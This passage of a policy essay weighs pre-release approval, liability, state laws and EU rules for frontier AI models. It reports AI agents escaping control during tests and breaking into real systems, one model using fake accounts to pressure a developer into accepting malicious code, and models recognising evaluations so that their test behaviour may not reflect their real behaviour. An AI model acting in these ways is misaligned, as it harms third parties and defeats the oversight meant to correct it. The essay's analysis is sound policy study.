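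*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar structure for AI, in which private money would cover the first losses and the government would cover the excess. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for its coverage. The paper predicts that this would cause less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to companies what they need to fix. Either plan would need officials who could judge how dangerous each developer's models were. If the government set the premiums too low, it would be subsidising the most dangerous models. An opponent of approval who relies on insurance for the largest risks may therefore end up with a larger federal role than under voluntary testing, although the government still couldn't block a release.

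### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing how well the courts can deal with a frontier developer. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

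California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). The state seeks a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of OpenAI's gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major laboratory has found. Attorney General Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

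The suit shows one clear advantage of liability over a rule about releases: liability covers harm from a company's internal tests. The state can also sue on behalf of many people who each suffered too little to sue for themselves. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta makes the externality argument that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

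The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion. A court order to stop the harm may matter more, but to write one, a judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate. The judge would be doing much the same job as a safety regulator, without any technical staff.

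California has also had trouble getting information. In late September, Attorney General Bonta announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI. The state says the company sent back mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. Four months after a well-publicised attack, the state says it still can't find out what happened, even with its subpoena power. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more if the case continues, but many cases settle before the evidence becomes public. This makes it harder for litigation to teach the industry what is dangerous, as Lyons hopes it will.

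The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own statements. California argues that the company knew the danger because it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it misled the public about its precautions when it described its monitoring and secure test environments. Holding companies to their promises is reasonable, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish fewer warnings and make vaguer promises. A law requiring them to publish their safety practices would limit that response.

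Even in a negligence case, OpenAI might not be protected by the fact that other laboratories have the same problem. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A court may still decide that a whole industry is careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. OpenAI's complaint of being singled out deserves some weight, since Bonta is an elected politician who chose which company to sue. But unlike the commerce secretary in June, he has to prove his case to a judge before the company must change anything.

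### Who decides how much liability there is

Relying on lawsuits still involves the government, because judges and legislatures decide what counts as negligence, who can sue and how much a company can owe. The rules also differ between states. Florida's June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged risks to the public includes a strict liability claim, names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's suit relies on different laws and seeks up to $2,500 per violation.

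Lawsuits and safety rules can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators know too little about each company's risks, and that companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the model, neither system alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better. A federal rule might set a few minimum precautions against catastrophe, while the threat of damages would give companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger that officials have missed. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval and liability already coexist in many regulated industries, though with some friction. A good liability system therefore weakens the case for approval but doesn't settle whether approval is needed.

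Some companies want less liability as well as less regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on frontier models. The trade could be worthwhile if federal testing prevented more harm than the lost lawsuits would have deterred. But the argument that courts make approval unnecessary assumes that people harmed by a model can sue its developer, so every exemption from liability weakens that argument.

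## Who knows enough to judge a model before it is released?

Judging a model before release requires predicting how it will behave, whereas a court judges it after it has done harm, when much of the evidence already exists. No single office has all the knowledge that would help with that prediction. The developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in its own tests, while intelligence and security agencies know which hostile groups want such a tool and which American systems are easiest to break. Lyons sees the developer's knowledge as a reason to let the developer decide. Critics reply that a company can miss or hide problems with its model.

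### What companies and officials can't see

A developer can learn of a danger before anyone else, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's policy, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Outsiders couldn't have worked out from public information that Astra might have reached this level.

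Companies also use some models only internally. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that developers may not disclose what these models can do, leaving officials "in the dark" about how far the technology has advanced. They want the president to survey the leading developers every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which already lets him collect confidential information about what American industry can do.

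But a developer can overlook important evidence in its own files. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, it came across records the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. So Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in, and it noticed partly because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders. OpenAI was also slow in July, and admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

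Officials lack most of this information but have some of their own. Suppose a developer finds that its model can disable a type of pump controller. The developer may not know that dozens of water utilities rely on that controller, or that a foreign government has been studying it. An agency might know both. Sexton argues that a government office would get such classified information more easily than a private auditor.

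Knowledge in one part of the government doesn't always reach another part either. Sexton notes that the officials who received Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. They had little experience judging models when they received this new information.

### The case that officials can't judge

The simplest objection to federal testing is that the testers have very little money. Published figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, with Sexton giving the higher figure. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including support, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. Those 50 would have to cover hacking, chemistry, biology and foreign models. The companies they examine could also offer them much higher salaries.

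The cybersecurity agency CISA, which the June order also included in the reviews, had lost about 1,000 employees, or a third of its workforce, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. In May it planned to hire just over 300. These shortages are a good reason to doubt what federal testers can do now, but a weaker reason to oppose federal testing in general, because Congress could fix them with a sum that is tiny by industry standards.

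More money would not solve every problem, because a model's abilities depend on how people use it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). An official who had cleared those other models after the first round would have missed what they could do with a tool that attackers could easily add.

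Lyons's contrast between drugs and language models rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which he takes from his AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell. With a risk, people can estimate the odds of a known harm, whereas under uncertainty they don't know what might happen. The distinction is a strong objection to any official's promise that a model is safe in general, but it is a weaker objection when the official asks a narrow question, such as whether the model can break into a particular network.

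Users will also find things that testers don't. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million people then each have ten conversations a day with the model, it will happen about ten times a day. Good testers improve on these odds because they look for weaknesses on purpose. But several teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still had a new technique to report within three days.

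Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limitations: models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities.

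This makes good results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models are safer if better training explains the improvement, but they may be no safer if they have become better at spotting tests. Anthropic's engineers have full access to the models and still can't settle the question to everyone's satisfaction, so the problem is as serious for self-regulation as for federal review.

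### How a weak test can do harm

Simple arithmetic shows when Lyons is right that a certificate would create false confidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 frontier models have a dangerous ability, and a test never flags any of the other 90.

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.1% |
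| 50% | 5 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 7 | 7.2% |
| No test | 10 | 10% |

A pass on the 30% test is weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 7.2%. The test still does some good as long as nobody takes fewer precautions because of it. But suppose developers without a certificate release each model to selected partners first, and this precaution prevents half of the dangerous models from causing harm. With no test, five of ten dangerous models cause harm. With the weak test, officials stop three of the ten, and if developers then release the other seven straight to the public, all seven cause harm.

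In this example, the test must catch more than half of the dangerous models to be better than no test. But if developers kept their precautions after a pass, the weak test would cut harmful releases from five to three and a half on average. An agency can therefore avoid much of the false confidence by reporting exactly what it tested and found, without declaring the model safe. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, accepts that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

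### What Britain's testers have measured

The best evidence that a public body can measure a dangerous ability comes from Britain. The British government set up AISI in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI tests how well models can hack partly by using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

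AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers planted no way in because they wanted to see whether a model could find one by itself. Each model received a goal and a connection to the network, but no login details.

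On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Such a test is therefore cheap to run, and most of the expense is paying the specialists who design it and interpret the results.

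These results do not mean that an ordinary customer could use either model to rob a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and no human defenders were watching it. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

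A test like this can show much more convincingly that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. GPT-6 Astra's success shows that it can break into a fairly well-protected network under the conditions of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better harness might have helped it succeed. Lyons's objection therefore applies mainly to certificates of safety. Officials looking for signs of danger can learn a lot from a few runs.

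They should still use more than one test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from Sol's 17%, and neither model solved any elite challenges. An official who saw only these results would report a large improvement with clear limits, whereas the Zero Energy results alone would suggest a jump from complete failure to complete success.

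Tests also become outdated quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". AISI's estimates of progress have become outdated just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models soon surpassed that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If Congress wrote a particular test into law, new models might make it useless before the first review was complete.

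Official testers can cause accidents too. In hacking tests of Mythos 5 that it reported in August, AISI deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default, and on October 1 it described further security changes and acknowledged that work remained. The incident is a warning for supporters of federal testing, because an agency that tests more models needs more secure facilities as well as more staff.

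### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Outsiders can also check the reasoning behind a company's claim that its models are safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

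Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which will no longer be reassuring as models improve. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

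METR had more access for a second review, published in November, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its own conclusion. Independent reviewers can therefore disagree with a company about important details even when they share its overall view.

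The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions. METR itself was left with some doubt, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

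Companies have sometimes agreed to such reviews without being legally required to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. This supports the case for voluntary arrangements. But a developer with something to hide is the most likely to decline, and officials may learn little from its refusal if other companies also decline for ordinary commercial reasons.

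### When a government hears too late

A review before release may not help with incidents elsewhere. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

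The delay could have been much more harmful if an agent had copied passwords or patients' records, because the government would have spent three months without changing the passwords or warning the patients. A legal duty to report incidents promptly would be a more direct remedy than a test before release. It would also have limits, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic's missed break-in from January shows how long noticing can take.

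Officials who rely on a company's report also get the company's interpretation. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. It later walked this back, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. An independent evaluator with the original records could have challenged that interpretation before Congress relied on it.

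### Two companies report weaknesses in cryptography

By the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given officials information that they could not easily have found themselves. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that they see no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses.

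The companies reported their findings to the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when, though no federal AI law required them to. Their reports allowed officials to act, and on December 2 the government urged a faster move to the newer standards. Both companies brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

This is a good example for opponents of approval. The companies looked for a danger, found it and reported it, much as Lyons would expect. A rule about releases might have added little, because the discovery was dangerous even if neither model was ever released. The companies also argue that a domestic restriction would not stop others from finding the same weaknesses, because laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

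Critics can reply that the outcome depended on the goodwill of two companies. If the companies had stayed silent, officials might not have known that the move to the newer standards had become urgent. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates they found them, so outsiders can't check. As with OpenAI's pause in August, the threat of government intervention may also have influenced them. Their conduct is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a less cautious developer would do.

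The episode also shows why government specialists are useful. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the Americans, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Federal officials can also require changes to government networks, which no AI company can do.

They were less successful at informing the public. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA in its own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that conflicting warnings unsettled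 markets that week, and that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

Companies can publish a discovery more easily when it threatens nobody. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two other attacks that the company's researchers developed with Mythos Preview and published in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so other cryptographers could study the methods safely. But publishing the methods that the two companies are now withholding could help attackers before companies and agencies have changed their systems. The public has good reason to accept temporary secrecy, but it also has to trust the people who decide how long it lasts.

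Disclosure can also expose a company to new demands. According to Digg, the New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. The request may have been sensible, but if companies come to expect every frank report to lead to restrictions, some will probably report less.

### Which gaps can testing and disclosure close?

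Testing and disclosure provide different kinds of knowledge, so a federal office that had only one of them would miss a good deal.

| What officials or the public don't know | What testing adds | What disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can carry out a particular kind of attack | Strong evidence if it succeeds, weaker evidence if it fails | The developer's own results, which may come from an easier test |
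| What has gone wrong inside the company | Very little | A great deal, once the company has noticed |
| Whether an ability matches a secret threat | A good answer, if the testers have security clearance | Little, unless officials also share what they know |
| Whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Only hints | Only hints, since the developer doesn't know either |
| What millions of users will do with it | A small sample | Reports of harm after it happens |

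Because of the first three gaps, the government has a useful job even if companies keep the final decision. Officials can measure a few dangerous abilities and compare the results with intelligence that no developer has. They can do neither well on CAISI's present budget, and they will hear about most internal failures only if companies choose to report them or a law requires it.

More government spending cannot close the last two gaps. An official who insisted on closing them first would never approve a model, and a developer's claim to have closed them would not be credible. Developers and officials can still limit the damage by releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it, but only while the developer can withdraw it.

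## If the federal government stays out, who decides instead?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but this protects the public only if the developer does it in time. If the federal government stays out, other governments can still press a company to act. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union can require a company to take a model off its market. Developers abroad also make decisions that affect Americans, because anyone can download the models they publish.

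### Three states with nearly the same law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of the risks they found. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophe. The law counts "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

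New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, because it would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as now largely identical in scope. Illinois then passed SB 315, which closely mirrors both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires one.

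| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Power to block a release | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026 |

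The dates for California and New York come from KPMG, the accounting firm. Illinois statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so the state's audits have probably not begun.

All three laws require disclosure and leave the release decision with the company. Even the Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The laws also set a high threshold for harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older laws about public nuisance and unfair competition.

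Still, these laws give the public more information than federal officials have. California's law requires the developers it covers to publish their safety plans, whereas the White House has kept its own review framework secret since August.

### The complaint about a patchwork

Companies that sell one product nationwide dislike following different rules in each state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills, 150 of which have become law. A developer can't easily offer a different model in each state, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there.

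This objection would be very strong if states could block releases. If five states each required approval, and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing a given model, the model would pass all five only 59% of the time. A refusal by one large state could also keep the model from the rest of the country, if the developer decided it wasn't worth releasing elsewhere.

Disclosure laws conflict much less, because a company can usually send one safety plan to several states. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the "overwhelming convergence" between New York and California the most important fact about their laws. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.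 Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites as signs of an emerging consensus. Many of the other state bills cover subjects such as chatbots and children, so the total of 1,200 is a poor measure of the burden on frontier releases.

Convergence doesn't satisfy everyone. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, written on behalf of start-ups, warns that a standard designed for the largest developers also affects small firms that build on their models. The effect is indirect, since the revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the main duties, but a frontier developer could raise its prices to cover some of its costs or impose stricter terms of use.

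Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois defended his state's law by saying that federal politicians ought to pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many are "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. He has a point that states have acted where Congress has not, since California already has a binding frontier AI law in force. But states are a limited check because they have no intelligence agencies to tell them which abilities a foreign enemy wants, and no equivalent of CAISI to test a model. California had trouble getting OpenAI's incident records even with a subpoena.

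### Overriding the states is a federal act

President Trump promised in December 2025 to seek a federal standard that would override state AI laws, and the White House published its proposal in March 2026. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration wanted rules "minimally burdensome" to AI companies and defended preemption partly by attacking what it called "woke" state laws. Two earlier attempts at preemption had failed in Congress. The first failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

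Someone who wants the federal government to stay out of AI but also to override state AI laws has to explain which principle they are relying on. If the aim is less government at every level, the two demands are consistent. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly so that states can't obstruct trade across their borders. A federal law that removed state restrictions without adding new ones would leave companies freer than before.

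If the objection is to federal power itself, it conflicts with the demand for preemption, because a preemption statute imposes one policy on 50 states. Its supporters can't easily also argue that officials in Washington know too little to choose a policy for the whole country. Wildavsky's case for trial and error also favours letting a few states try different laws. Illinois may find that audits catch problems California's reports miss, or that they produce paperwork without catching any problems.

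Preemption could also block the lawsuits that opponents of approval want to rely on, because negligence and public nuisance are mainly matters of state law. If Congress broadly barred states from regulating frontier models, OpenAI could argue that the statute blocked California's suit. A narrower statute could override state rules about releases and keep ordinary liability, but federal judges would have to decide which state laws it overrode. The main frontier bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

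### What Brussels can order

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, more power over American models than any of the three states has. According to the Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and they must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and obtain access to a model for evaluation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

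The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic harm in the Union. The AI Office can hold talks with the company before any of these requests. The Act therefore combines compulsory disclosure with a power to suspend, but a developer does not need approval before releasing a model. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $1.2 billion for a company that sells $40 billion a year.

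The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked the companies for more detail on the break-ins and whether they affected any organisations in the EU, and is studying the replies.

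The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the European law would miss incidents during testing, as would an American rule limited to releases.

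Staffing is a problem in Brussels too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A developer could respond to a European order by closing its service in Europe and keeping it running in the United States, so the order would not directly take a model away from Americans. But a company that strengthened a model's safeguards to satisfy European regulators would probably use them everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. If Congress does nothing, European officials will therefore have some influence over the models Americans use, under a law Americans had no vote on. That is a problem for anyone who opposes federal review mainly because distant officials would make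 the decision.

### How far behind are the open models?

Many opponents of approval think an American rule would be pointless because foreign developers would release equally capable models anyway. Whether they are right depends on the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days from when a public closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model,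 was 177 days behind.

Other measurements put the lag between three and ten months.

*Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap in general ability at four months in early 2026, up from three in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four-month gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in hacking ability was longer, at six to seven months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in October.

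Governments have found similar gaps. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. From this lag of about five months, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the abilities available to everyone had increased.

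| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days on December 3 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months | AISI |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days on December 3 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |

The choice of test affects these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, which would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. However, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October.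 Raschka points out that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Some foreign rivals keep their weights private. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November, so it could still withdraw the model, but American officials could not force it to. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October. Raschka's December comparison includes neither model, since it covers only the leading Chinese and American open-weight models.

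American companies could also lose their lead because of a review. If every American model had come out 30 days later and Moonshot had worked at the same speed, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would still have appeared 34 days after an American model of the same standard. With the 90-day hold in an early draft of the June order, Kimi would have come out 26 days before the American model. The foreign-competition argument is therefore much stronger against a three-month review than against a one-month review.

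The longer-term balance depends partly on computing power. About 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This makes it harder for Chinese developers to take a lasting lead, though they still follow closely. They may also train their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. If they rely on it heavily, a delay in American releases would slow them too, and Kimi's hypothetical lead would shrink or disappear.

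### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because officials feared that criminals and hostile governments would use it to hide their messages. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if they weakened its encryption, usually to a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2^88 times as many.

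The problems with these controls became clear over time. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message protected by Netscape's export-grade encryption in eight days. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but some of the weak encryption remained in use. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into falling back on export-grade keys.

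Defenders of free release can draw two good lessons from this. Controls on software lose their purpose when foreigners already have an equivalent, and weakening a product for foreigners can weaken it for everyone. Similarly, when Fable 5 was suspended, an order about foreign nationals left Americans without the model too.

But the comparison fails in two ways. First, the mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a competent programmer could write a usable program without a large company's resources. Training a frontier model does require such resources, which is why a lag of several months exists at all. Second, encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The precedent is strong evidence against trying to keep an ability from the rest of the world for years, but much weaker evidence against a one-month hold that lets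 American defenders use a model first.

### What defenders can do with a few months

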